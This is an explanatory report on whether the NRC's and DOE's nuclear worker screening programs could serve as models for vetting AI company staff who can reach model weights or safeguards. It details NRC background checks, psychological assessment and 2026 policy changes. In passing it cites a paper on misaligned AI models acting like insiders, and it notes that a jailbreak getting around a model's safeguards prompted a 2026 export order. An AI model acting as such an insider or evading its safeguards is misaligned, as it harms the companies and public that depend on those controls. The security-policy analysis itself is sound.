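# Nuclear Worker Screening Programs as Models for Vetting AI Company Staff

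## The two nuclear programs and why they are considered for AI staff

The United States has two programs for screening the people who work closest to nuclear reactors, nuclear weapons and weapons material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear power plants, requires the companies that operate those plants to check that their workers are trustworthy and fit for duty, meaning not impaired by drugs, alcohol, fatigue or another cause. The Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and production sites, re-certifies the people in its most sensitive nuclear jobs every year under its Human Reliability Program (HRP).

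Companies that build the most advanced AI models have a roughly similar problem. Some of their employees can access the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Others can change or disable the safeguards that keep a model from helping with harmful tasks such as cyberattacks. No federal screening program comparable to the nuclear ones covers these employees. Few writers have examined how much of the nuclear programs could be applied to them, and the question remains open.

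### Insiders and clearances

An insider is a person who could use authorized access to steal, sabotage or leak. Some insiders act willingly and some under pressure. The US government's usual definition, which *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes, also takes in people who do harm "unwittingly", for instance because somebody has tricked them. (That paper is about AI models that behave like insiders. The nuclear programs, with their interviews and drug tests, deal only with the human kind.)

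Badges and passwords do little to stop insiders, who already have them. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo's essay on protecting AI systems from the most capable foreign governments, lists bribery, extortion and planted job candidates among the attacks that work through people. A check before hiring might catch a planted candidate, and perhaps an applicant with ruinous debts, but it can't protect against blackmail that starts three years later. This is one reason both nuclear programs keep monitoring people after granting them access.

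A security clearance is the federal government's decision that a person may see classified information. An AI company cannot simply order clearances for its staff, even though the investigators, forms and criteria already exist. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, ties a clearance to a need for classified information in the person's work. It also rules out granting one merely to let someone move about a controlled area. An AI company's weights are trade secrets but not ordinarily government secrets. An engineer who guards them may never need to see classified information, and in that case would not meet the order's requirement.

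The same order generally reserves clearances for US citizens. An agency can give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to classified information for a particular program, but that exception would not cover a company's research staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That estimate overstates the share who are not citizens, because it includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, and the companies do not publish their own figures. Even so, a citizens-only rule would probably exclude a large part of the people who build these models.

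Clearances have a narrower use at AI companies. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, suggests clearing selected employees so that intelligence agencies can warn them about threats. It notes that cleared employees need specially secured rooms to receive the information, that newer companies may lack the facilities to handle it, and that there are limits on sharing it within the company. Clearing employees for this purpose does not settle how a company should decide whom to trust with its model weights.

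### What the NRC requires of plant operators

Every company the NRC licenses to operate a nuclear power plant (a licensee) must run an access authorization program. The program is meant to protect against an insider at the plant, according to the NRC's *Access Authorization Programs*. It governs unescorted access to the plant's protected area, which is the fenced and guarded part of the site, and to the vital areas inside it, which hold the equipment most important for safety. People with this access must be "trustworthy and reliable", which the NRC uses to mean that they pose no unreasonable risk to public safety or security, including by sabotage. The program covers contractors, subcontractors and vendors as well as the licensee's own employees. The licensee checks each person's work, military, criminal, credit and education history, talks to references, and arranges a psychological screening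 and drug and alcohol tests. Afterward, a trained supervisor watches for changes in behavior.

The NRC first put these duties into a separate rule, 10 CFR 73.56, in 1991. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it acted without waiting to write a new rule, advising plant operators on 14 September and again on 6 October to tighten security. It made some of this advice binding by order in February 2002, and on 7 January 2003 it issued a separate order on access authorization that took effect immediately. The NRC could act this quickly because every plant operator already held a license from it. It did not publish the details of the resulting security measures.

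In March 2009, the NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) turned the orders into a standing rule and added provisions based on several years of experience with them. Existing plants had until 31 March 2010 to comply, eight and a half years after the attacks. The revised section on access authorization made licensees share information about workers with one another, expanded behavioral observation, and required repeat checks of criminal and credit records for everyone with unescorted access. For certain critical jobs, it added a new psychological assessment every five years. It also set requirements for people who could harm a plant's safety or security by electronic means. This last addition is the most relevant to AI companies, where the asset to protect is a set of files that an insider can reach without being physically near it. On 26 June 2026, the NRC proposed large changes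 to the program.

### What DOE adds for its most sensitive jobs

The HRP is for nuclear weapons work. According to the Department of Energy's guide for employees, it covers people who have access to, guard or transport Category I special nuclear material, which means the quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium that need the strictest protection. It also covers people who work with nuclear explosives and people who know the weak points in the systems that protect these shipments on the road. Managers can nominate other jobs from which a person could do serious damage to national security, but they must first consider whether physical or administrative controls would make the designation unnecessary, and put those controls in place if practical.

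The program is meant to keep people away from weapons and weapons material if their judgment or reliability is in doubt, whether because of illness, drinking, disloyalty or anything else. Workers must be certified before they start a job with access to either, and certification lasts 12 months.

DOE created the HRP in 2004 by merging two earlier programs. The Personnel Security Assurance Program had dealt mainly with access to weapons material, and the Personnel Assurance Program with work on nuclear explosives. The list of covered jobs still reflects both. The department revised the HRP's rule, 10 CFR Part 712, in 2018. Its guide for employees is undated and may predate that revision, so the rule governs where the two differ.

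### Where the two programs part ways

At a nuclear power plant, the company licensed to operate the plant screens the workers, and the NRC writes the rules and inspects. A reviewing official who works for the licensee can grant, deny or withdraw unescorted access. Workers, including contractors, can have this access for years without a security clearance, which is the government's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information.

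Unlike that process, the HRP requires a candidate to hold a Q clearance, DOE's highest, so the government has already investigated the person. The yearly certification is an additional check. As part of it, DOE's personnel security staff review the person's security file and resolve any security concern under the department's clearance rules. Without the clearance, the HRP would lose a good part of its evidence and the procedure for judging that evidence.

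An AI company could therefore copy the general design of the NRC program without asking the government to clear anyone, although state law, especially California's, limits what an employer may do on its own. It could copy only parts of the HRP, such as the yearly medical and psychological reviews or the supervisor's annual report, and would have to find a substitute for the rest.

The regulations obscure this difference by using "access authorization" for both things. DOE's guide uses the phrase "Q security clearance (access authorization)", while the NRC's access authorization programs cover entry to a power plant and involve no clearance. The NRC also uses the phrase for clearances in 10 CFR Part 25, its rule on access to classified information. If a nuclear worker "holds an access authorization", those words alone don't show whether the government or an electric utility made the decision.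 From here on, the phrase refers only to power-plant access.

### Why the question came up in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government offered to help AI companies vet their staff, and a week later it barred one company's foreign employees from accessing two of the company's models.

The offer is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). President Trump signed it on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations commentary *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Most of the memorandum is about getting AI into military and intelligence agencies faster. Section 4(c), however, directs the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most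 advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" shared threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, better protection for data centers, and "assisting with personnel vetting".

Those four words are the memorandum's whole public text on screening company staff. They set no standard, name no jobs, and give nobody new power over an employee. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may contain more. The officials had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop the partnerships. The group includes DOE, which has long experience of certifying people for dangerous work, but not the NRC, although the NRC's program is the one that private employers run.

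On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It required a license before any export or transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). US export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every customer.

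A second letter on 26 June lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for "Anthropic's foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until the department dropped the controls on 30 June, Just Security reports. Foreign staff therefore lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days.

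The episode is weak evidence about insiders. The reported worry was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and neither Anthropic's statement nor Mayer Brown's account mentions misconduct by an employee. The letter's legal basis is also disputed. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds unprecedented. On 18 June, four Members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether his department had followed the public notice process that the statute requires.

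The letter sorted people overnight by nationality alone, regardless of what they had done. Just Security cites a report by The Information that administration officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but that industry resistance kept the idea out of an executive order in June. A company that already screened each person with sensitive access, to a standard the government respected, might have been able to offer that screening as an alternative to a blanket ban. This is a guess, but that possibility is a large part of why vetting now interests the companies as well as the government.

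### Who has proposed the nuclear programs as a template

Hardly anyone has explicitly proposed the nuclear programs as a model for vetting AI staff. The clearest instance is a single clause in Nevo's essay. Nevo wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, working with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, to develop screening for AI personnel with access to sensitive systems. Nevo says this may require new legal frameworks and exemptions from employment law, and that the NRC "provides precedent" for this. Nevo does not describe the NRC's checks or say which of them an AI company should copy. The clause can naturally be read as citing precedent for the legal exemption as much as for the screening itself.

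Mitch and colleagues instead use reactor regulation as a case study, alongside chemical plants, electricity and health care, to learn how an overseer gets private companies to adopt security standards. They warn against treating any of these regimes as a best practice to replicate. In their proposals, personnel vetting is a government service that AI developers might gain wider access to. Proposals to use the HRP are even harder to find, perhaps because it first requires a security clearance.

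The most developed scheme for vetting AI staff to come out of the events of June, published in Just Security, is based on technology control plans, the written procedures that defense contractors and chip makers have long used to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models, or who test models for help with weapons or hacking, would also face a review of their foreign contacts and financial ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would get the closest scrutiny, on criteria adapted from those for security clearances. Matching the checks to the job makes sense, and the NRC and DOE do it too. But because the scheme grew out of export law, it is written around foreign employees. An American with gambling debts and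 access to the weights is not its main concern, whereas a nuclear plant would put him through the same checks as anyone else seeking unescorted access.

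## Which nuclear plant jobs are screened, and how strictly

How closely plant operators check a worker depends mainly on what the job would let that person do. The governing rule, 10 CFR 73.56 (*Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*), covers four groups of people and sets stricter checks for a list of critical jobs. Separate, lighter rules apply to some advanced reactors and to the radioactive sources that hospitals and industry use. Changes the NRC proposed in June 2026 would extend the lighter treatment to more plants, but the agency had not adopted them by early December.

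### Who has to go through screening

The broadest screened group is everyone, from engineers to cleaners, whom the licensee plans to let into the plant's protected or vital areas unescorted.

The rule also covers anyone whose duties let them act electronically, on site or remotely, in ways that could harm the plant's safety, security or emergency readiness, even if they never enter the plant. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff explained the reasoning in *Staff Discussion of Part 73 Access Authorization* (2021), a preliminary paper on a companion rule for advanced reactors that uses the same wording. The paper was marked as not an official agency position. The staff had remote operators and information technology workers in mind, and noted that someone with remote access to plant equipment may have greater privileges than the authorized people on site.

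The rule requires a less thorough criminal history check for staff who work only remotely than for cleaners. Anyone who will enter the plant unescorted, including network staff, undergoes a fingerprint-based check. For a person who does not have unescorted access and isn't expected to need it, the licensee instead reviews records from state or local courts and agencies where the person has lived. A remote administrator with a conviction in a state where they have never lived could pass that check.

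The rule covers guards because it applies to everyone who helps carry out the plant's protective strategy, which is its plan for defeating an attack. The rule's examples are armed officers, alarm station operators and leaders of tactical response teams.

The people who do the screening must pass it as well, including the reviewing official, reviewers employed by contractors, the psychologists who assess applicants, and anyone who manages the databases that hold applicants' files. Outside investigators who gather records for the licensee get a shorter check of their identity, local criminal record, credit, character and last three years of employment. The 2021 staff paper says only that people who make access decisions must be trustworthy. But a corrupt reviewing official could let in any number of insiders, and the files, which include debts, arrests and psychological findings, would be useful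 to anyone looking for an employee to blackmail.

A licensee may add other people to its program if it chooses, including employees of its contractors and vendors.

### Vital areas and escorts

In normal conditions, workers who have passed the screening may enter a vital area unescorted only if they are on the licensee's list for that area. The list may include only people who still need access to that area for their work. A manager or supervisor who directs their work there must approve the list, then update and reapprove it at least every 31 days.

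Entry to a vital area therefore requires a reviewing official to decide that a person is trustworthy and a manager to decide that the person needs to be there. An engineer who moves to another project can lose access to a pump room within a month, even if they are still considered trustworthy. The list thus limits how much of the plant an insider can reach if the background check missed them.

Someone who has not been screened can still enter with an escort, who must keep them under observation. But a licensee may not let someone into a protected or vital area, even with an escort, if another licensee has denied that person access or ended it on unfavorable terms. The person also may not take electronic actions that could harm the plant, even under supervision. Both bans last until the person completes the full screening that a new applicant would face.

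### The jobs that get stricter checks

Section 73.56(i)(1)(v)(B) lists the jobs that count as critical to a plant's safe and secure operation. People in these jobs face more frequent rechecks. Before they get access, they must also have a clinical interview with a psychologist or psychiatrist, which other applicants need only if their scores on a psychological test raise a concern.

The rule's descriptions of several jobs explain why they are on the list. Site security managers and supervisors, corporate security managers and security training instructors know the plant's defensive strategies in detail, and an attacker with that knowledge could plan around the defenses. Site access authorization managers can grant access to other people. The employees who search for weapons and explosives could let some through.

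The list also includes network administrators and the IT staff who secure plant networks. It covers anyone with "access, extensive knowledge, or administrative control" over the digital systems covered by the NRC's cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54. Read literally, that could include every employee who logs in to one of those systems. The two job examples suggest that the NRC mainly meant people who run or defend the networks, but licensees have some room to decide which lower-level users to include.

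The list also includes armed officers and responders, alarm station operators, response team leaders and armorers, along with reactor operators, senior reactor operators and "non-licensed operators". The rule gives no reasons for including these jobs, presumably because the reasons are obvious. Guards carry the weapons that protect the plant, and operators control its equipment. Non-licensed operators are perhaps the least expected entry. They work mostly outside the control room, monitoring instruments or running equipment as a licensed operator directs. They are on the list because of their access to equipment, much more than their seniority.

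The list does not name maintenance mechanics or design engineers, although some work on safety equipment. They get the ordinary screening unless they also hold a listed role. The NRC seems to have reserved stricter screening for people who control systems, weapons or access, and people who know how the plant would be defended.

### Lighter screening where less can go wrong

In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, a new licensing framework meant for advanced reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* lists graded security requirements among the framework's main features. As one result, plants that qualify can use a lighter screening rule, 10 CFR 73.120 (*Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*).

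This rule covers the same four groups, including people with remote electronic access, and requires them to be trustworthy and reliable. It does not require a psychological assessment. Workers must watch for worrying behavior, in person or by video, and report it, but the licensee does not have to provide the training and examinations required at an ordinary plant. The licensee must keep a current list of people with unescorted access, but the list does not need the 31-day approvals. The licensee's reviewing official reviews each person's access once a year.

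In 2021 the NRC staff called this lighter kind of observation less stringent but "equally effective", and compared it to the Department of Homeland Security's "If you see something, say something" campaign. They offered no evidence that it was equally effective, and if they were right, the full training at ordinary plants would be hard to justify. They argued more convincingly that a missed warning sign matters less at a plant where an accident or attack would do little harm off site.

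Whether a plant qualifies depends on its design, not its workforce. The staff's 2021 draft required the applicant to show by analysis that radiation doses beyond the site from a release of radioactive material would stay within set limits. On 26 June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed letting other reactors use 73.120 if they pass a more elaborate test of the same kind.

The proposed test is about "target sets". A target set is a combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would cause the harm that the plant's security exists to prevent. The licensee would have to look for "achievable" ones, and a set is achievable if three things are true of it:

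1. Attackers who fit the design basis threat, the description of attackers against which a nuclear facility must be able to defend itself, could destroy or disable it.
2. Once the attackers could no longer interfere, the plant could not repair the situation before a release exceeded the reference doses in the NRC's licensing rules.
3. The loss of the set would lead irreversibly to a release above those doses.

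To move to the lighter screening, a licensee would have to show that no achievable target set exists, without counting on alarms, operators or armed guards. That would also free it from most of the NRC's physical protection rule for power reactors. A licensee that could make the case only by counting on its guards or operators could narrow its physical security program to protect those measures, but would keep the full screening. This condition makes sense for insider risk, since an operator's trustworthiness matters a good deal when the plant's safety depends on that operator stepping in.

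An AI company would struggle to make a comparable showing for model weights that one employee can copy.

Lighter screening also applies to radioactive sources, under 10 CFR Part 37. The NRC and 40 states that share its authority oversee roughly 80,000 quantities of radioactive material large enough to need special protection, in medicine, industry and research. The organization holding the material appoints a reviewing official, investigates the background of people who will have unescorted access, and sends their fingerprints to the FBI. The lighter reactor rule uses this background investigation and adds a credit check.

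| Who | Psychological assessment | Training in behavioral observation | Criminal record recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most workers at an ordinary plant | Test; interview if the scores raise concern | Required | Within 5 years |
| Critical jobs at an ordinary plant | Test and interview | Required | Within 3 years |
| All covered workers at a qualifying advanced reactor | None | None required | Within 10 years |
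| People with access to large radioactive sources | None | None required | Every 10 years |

In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed to drop the last of these rechecks, the ten-year reinvestigation for access to radioactive sources. It said that no reinvestigation had led a licensee to revoke anyone's access since the requirement took effect in March 2013, although the notice does not give the number of reinvestigations done. This is a fair reason to doubt the value of a check done once a decade, but it is weaker evidence about more frequent checks. Reviewing officials can withdraw access at any time if they learn something new, so they may have removed some people before a reinvestigation came due.

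### What the NRC proposed in June 2026

The June proposal came out of Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025. The order required the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and, in section 5(g), to cut unnecessary burdens in reactor security and respond to credible risks. The NRC released its proposal on 23 June 2026 and officially published it three days later. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes* describes the 253-page document as an "omnibus" of loosely related changes. The changes cover drug testing and fatigue, the storage of spent fuel, the protection of classified information, and physical security, under which the NRC includes access authorization.

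The common idea is to replace prescriptive rules, which specify what a licensee must do, with performance-based ones, which specify what it must achieve. For example, plants must currently have at least ten armed responders, but the proposal would let each licensee work out how many it needs to defeat the design basis threat. A plant could also use modern sensors to detect intruders instead of meeting a fixed level of outdoor lighting.

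The changes to personnel screening are more modest. None that the NRC describes would remove any job at an ordinary operating plant from the program. Licensees could stop rechecking workers' credit and skip the annual supervisory review for anyone whose supervisor sees them often enough to form an informed opinion. Random drug testing would become less frequent for most employees, but not for those with critical safety or security duties. The deadline for new plants to start full screening would move from before the first fuel arrives on site to before it goes into the reactor. The NRC already allowed this for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in 2021.

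The proposal would also change the screening standard from "high assurance" that workers are trustworthy to "reasonable assurance". The NRC's commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same thing in practice. If so, the new wording should not change who gets access.

The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Almost all of the savings would go to the industry, and the agency would save only $3.4 million to $6.7 million. The total also includes guards, drug testing and spent fuel, so it does not show what personnel screening costs or how much the screening changes would save.

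### Guards, screening and the proposal's critics

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticized nuclear plant security, attacked the proposal on the day the NRC released it. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, says the aim is simply to save reactor owners money. He objects mainly that security forces would no longer have to prevent an attack that releases more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and that owners could dismiss their armed responders and rely on the local police. He argues that the police may arrive late and lack the training to fight terrorists. He also notes that the NRC has abolished the security office it set up after the 11 September 2001 attacks. He does welcome the proposal's stronger protection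 for a type of uranium fuel that terrorists might use in a weapon.

In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), chairman Ho Nieh says the existing regulations reflect the threats and technologies of the past, and that the new ones would remove unnecessary burden "without compromising security". The notice itself addresses Lyman's points more directly. Existing plants that already comply would not have to change anything, and they would meet the new release standard by continuing to prevent damage to the reactor core. A licensee that wanted to rely entirely on the police would first need the commissioners' approval. These are real safeguards, but they do not resolve Lyman's concern about what owners would be free to do. In a summary of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's comments, Miranda McGuire supports the proposal as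 a responsible approach to security at advanced reactors.

Lyman's objections are about guards and radiation releases. He does not object to the changes in personnel screening, but the new release standard could affect screening indirectly. Licensees would use the standard to show that they have no achievable target sets, so a more permissive one could let more plants drop psychological assessments. The effect on existing plants would probably be small, because they would have to show this without counting on guards or operators. The NRC expects its alternatives to suit mainly new designs that do not use ordinary water as a coolant.

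The screening changes also have problems. One would give more relief to licensees that join a government monitoring service such as the FBI's Rap Back, which sends an alert when someone with fingerprints on file has a new arrest or other criminal record. These alerts reduce the need to repeat criminal record checks. But the NRC would also let these licensees review their vital-area lists less often, which is harder to follow because an arrest alert doesn't help them decide whether an engineer still needs to enter the pump room.

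Oversight by both licensees and the NRC would also decrease. Under the proposal, licensees would audit their screening programs every 36 months instead of every 24, and their screening contractors every 24 months instead of every 12. The NRC says it could still judge how well the programs work through its own inspections. But it has approved a plan to cut routine security inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The plan retires the separate inspection procedures for access authorization and fitness for duty and moves the parts that matter most for risk into two broader procedures. Commissioner Bradley Crowell also told Congress in May that the staff the agency had lost were its most senior, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial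 reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

The public could comment on the proposal until 27 July 2026. The executive order gave the NRC nine months to propose its new rules and 18 months to finish them, making the final deadline 23 November 2026, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* reports that the agency has completed other rules under the order, including one on licensing hearings published on 3 November. By early December the NRC had not issued a final security rule, and licensees still had to follow the existing version of 73.56.

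## The background investigation and psychological assessment

A nuclear plant typically shuts down every 18 to 24 months to replace part of its fuel, and the licensee brings in hundreds of temporary workers for the few weeks this takes. A pipefitter who has never worked at a nuclear plant, for example, must undergo a background investigation and a psychological assessment before she can enter the protected area without an escort. Federal regulations (10 CFR 73.56) list what both must include. The outage contractor that employs her may do most of the checking, but only the licensee can grant her unescorted access.

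The rule sets minimums in fairly general terms. The industry's own guidance is *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. An institute task force wrote the first version after the NRC's 2003 order on access authorization.

### Consent and personal history

No part of the investigation may start until the pipefitter signs a consent form. The form also lets the licensee share what it learns with other plant operators. Investigators must tell her that she can review the information they collect and correct mistakes in it.

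An applicant may withdraw her consent at any time, but that ends her application. The investigators start no new checks but must finish those already under way. The licensee records her withdrawal and the reason she gave, and other licensees can see the record. She therefore can't hide what a former boss says about her by withdrawing after the investigators have called.

Next she fills in a personal history. The rule leaves the questions to each licensee's program, but they must cover whatever the reviewing official needs to judge her trustworthiness. She has to report any earlier denial of access and any access that another plant ended unfavorably. She usually doesn't have to report an administrative withdrawal, such as one caused by a late routine recheck.

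The licensee must warn her in writing that it can deny her access if she:

- refuses to consent to the investigation
- refuses to let licensees share her information
- withholds or falsifies her personal history
- fails to report an arrest or a similar legal action

The ban on falsification probably accounts for much of the background investigation's effect. If a shipyard fired an applicant two years ago for poor attendance, the reviewing official might well overlook it, but a false account of why she left is enough on its own to keep her out.

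### Identity, jobs, credit and references

To verify an applicant's identity, the investigators confirm that the Social Security number she gave is hers. The licensee also compares her claimed identity with the results of her fingerprint check.

The employment check goes back three years from the date an applicant applies, or to her eighteenth birthday if that is more recent. For the last year, investigators contact every employer, however short the job. For the two years before that, they contact only the employer she claims to have worked for longest in each calendar month. If she spent three weeks of one March at a shipyard and one week with a roofing company, they need only call the shipyard. Investigators could therefore miss that she was fired from a job 18 months ago after four days.

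The pipefitter must give the reason for any termination and say whether the employer would rehire her. Investigators question the employers by phone, fax or email, and keep a record of each call. They also find out what she did while unemployed. A veteran must describe the terms of discharge, the reason for leaving the service and any relevant disciplinary action. If someone was studying instead of working, investigators check whether they enrolled and whether their grades indicate that they took part in the classes.

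If an employer or school does not answer within three business days, the application can still proceed. The investigators note the failure in the file and get confirmation from at least one other source they have not already used. That source need only confirm that the applicant worked or studied where she claimed. A former coworker could do that without knowing why she left, which is often more useful to know. The rule requires only a "best effort" on employment history, and many American employers will confirm little beyond dates and job titles.

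The three-day deadline applies only to employers, schools and other organizations where she claims to have spent her time, not to the credit agency, her references or the FBI.

The credit check covers everything a national credit-reporting agency supplies about the applicant, with no cutoff date. It includes a search for fraud or misuse of Social Security numbers. The rule sets no limit on debt, so the reviewing official has to decide whether a foreclosure or a large medical debt is a reason for concern.

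Investigators also ask references whether she is known to be trustworthy and reliable. Close relatives and people in her household can't serve as references. The rule sets no minimum number of references and doesn't require investigators to find any she didn't name. Friends she chose will probably speak well of her, so this may be the weakest of the checks.

### The FBI record

The criminal history check would be the hardest part for an ordinary private employer to copy, because it depends on a federal statute that opens FBI records to plant operators. A companion rule, 10 CFR 73.57 (available on FindLaw), sets out the procedure. The licensee sends the pipefitter's fingerprints to the NRC, which passes them to the Attorney General for the FBI to search. The NRC then sends the licensee everything the FBI returns.

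The reviewing official must evaluate the applicant's entire criminal record, however old. Neither rule lists crimes that automatically disqualify an applicant. Under 73.57, a licensee may use the record only to decide on access. It cannot make a final denial solely because of an arrest that ended in dismissal or acquittal, or an arrest more than a year old whose outcome is unknown. The word "solely" allows the licensee to weigh such an arrest alongside other evidence. The licensee also may not use the record to discriminate by race, religion, national origin, sex or age, or in a way that infringes First Amendment rights.

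Criminal records contain mistakes, so the pipefitter gets a chance to correct hers. Before making a final decision against her, the licensee must show her what the FBI sent and give her at least 10 days to begin a challenge. She can challenge the record with the FBI or the police agency that supplied the entry. If she does, the licensee can't make a final denial based on that record until the FBI has confirmed or corrected it.

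Some people, including plant employees with an active security clearance, are exempt from the fingerprint check because the government has already done a similar check on them.

### Foreign nationals

Suppose the contractor also hires a turbine specialist from South Korea. The NRC's rule, unlike the order on security clearances, has no citizenship requirement, so he can get unescorted access on the same standard as the pipefitter. The main difference is in the identity check, where someone must confirm that his "non-immigration status", meaning the visa or other basis on which he is temporarily in the country, is what he claims.

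The NRC's *Personnel Access Authorization Requirements for Non-Immigrant Foreign Nationals* (2026), a notice sent to plant operators in February, explains how. The licensee needs information from a reliable source other than the applicant, so looking at his passport is not enough. One accepted source is SAVE, an immigration database that licensees can use for free. The licensee enters the applicant's name, date of birth and an identifying number, such as the one on his arrival record, and may get back a photo to compare with his documents. Results usually arrive within minutes, and the licensee can run the check before the applicant reaches the plant. Contractors have no access to SAVE but can use E-Verify, the government's system for confirming that employees may work in the United States.

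If SAVE shows that a foreign applicant has temporary permission to work, he passes this step, and the licensee does not have to check what kind of work his visa allows. If SAVE shows that he may not work, the licensee normally should not give him unescorted access for a job, although some business visitors can still qualify. The licensee can also have its own expert examine his papers, provided the expert is qualified to spot forgeries. If the work is urgent, the licensee can bring him in under escort.

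These checks exist because people have got past weaker ones. By August 2002, the NRC had learned of a person who received unescorted access to a reactor's vital areas with a fraudulent Social Security number and an alien registration card. In October 2017, NRC and Homeland Security investigators identified several foreign nationals who had been working under a status that did not permit work at a nuclear plant. The notice does not link any of these people to sabotage, but the cases show that a worker with the wrong papers could get through the whole process.

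Confirming his visa takes minutes, but learning about his past in South Korea is much harder. If he lacks seven years of credit history in the United States, the investigators must document all their attempts to get financial information from a relevant organization in South Korea. Section 73.56 applies the same rule to American citizens who have lived abroad. The rule doesn't require the attempts to succeed, so a record of several unanswered letters to a Korean bank could apparently satisfy it. His former employers in Korea get the same three business days to respond as the pipefitter's employers in Ohio, despite the time difference and perhaps the need for a translator.

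The criminal check provides even less information about recent arrivals. FBI records come mostly from American police agencies and courts, and neither NRC rule requires a police certificate from another country. A specialist who moved to the United States last month could have a clean FBI record because he had never lived there before. The reviewing official must still find that the accumulated information supports his trustworthiness, but the rule gives no guidance on how to treat a mostly blank file.

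### The proposal to loosen identity checks

In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed removing the identity checks on Social Security numbers and immigration status from the rule. Licensees would still have to verify that applicants are who they claim to be and compare their identity with any fingerprint results. Some accepted methods, such as using independent sources to confirm a foreign worker's status, would remain in NRC guidance, which licensees don't have to follow if they can meet the rule another way.

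The NRC was already moving in this direction in 2025. Its staff wrote in the September 2025 *Response to Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Providing Comments* that the institute's suggestions on checking foreign nationals appeared reasonable. The staff had met privately that July with licensees who wanted to use methods other than government databases. Until the rule changed, the staff planned to renew a policy of not citing licensees for certain violations of 73.56. The February notice reminded plant operators of a requirement that the agency proposed to delete four months later.

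The NRC argues that the change would give licensees flexibility, and that they would still tell the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which maintains the government's terrorist watch list, who has access. But a watch list check can miss someone who uses a false name, and fingerprints reveal a false name only if the authorities already have that person's prints under another one. Someone with no American record and convincing forged papers could pass both checks. The 2002 case centered on false identity documents of this kind.

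In practice the loss may be modest. Licensees must still verify identity, so they have little reason to give up a free database that returns results in minutes, and I-9 employment paperwork already requires employers to look at work documents. The danger is at plants that choose a weaker method. The NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), released on 17 July, extended the public comment period beyond the original deadline of 27 July.

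### The psychological assessment

The pipefitter also takes a standardized written test. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist interprets the results, looking for signs of disturbed personality or mental illness that could make her less trustworthy or reliable. Section 73.56 requires this assessment for every first-time applicant and for anyone who has been without unescorted access for more than 365 days.

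The test has several scales, and a psychologist or psychiatrist must set a threshold for each one in advance. If an applicant's scores raise a concern under these thresholds, she gets a clinical interview, as people in critical jobs always do. Setting the thresholds beforehand makes it harder to be lenient with an applicant the plant badly needs. The rule does not specify the thresholds, though, so the same answers could lead to an interview at one plant and not at another.

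If the psychologist finds something worrying, including a medical condition, they must consult medical staff. The reviewing official gets the results and a recommendation, and makes the decision.

The rule doesn't name a test, but plants have used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, or MMPI. Its publisher offers reports designed for the industry, and a sample of Butcher's *Nuclear Power Facility Adjustment Rating Report* describes the purpose as ensuring that employees "are free of psychological adjustment problems". The sample uses the MMPI-2, the 1989 revision of a test that University of Minnesota researchers first published in the early 1940s to help diagnose psychiatric patients.

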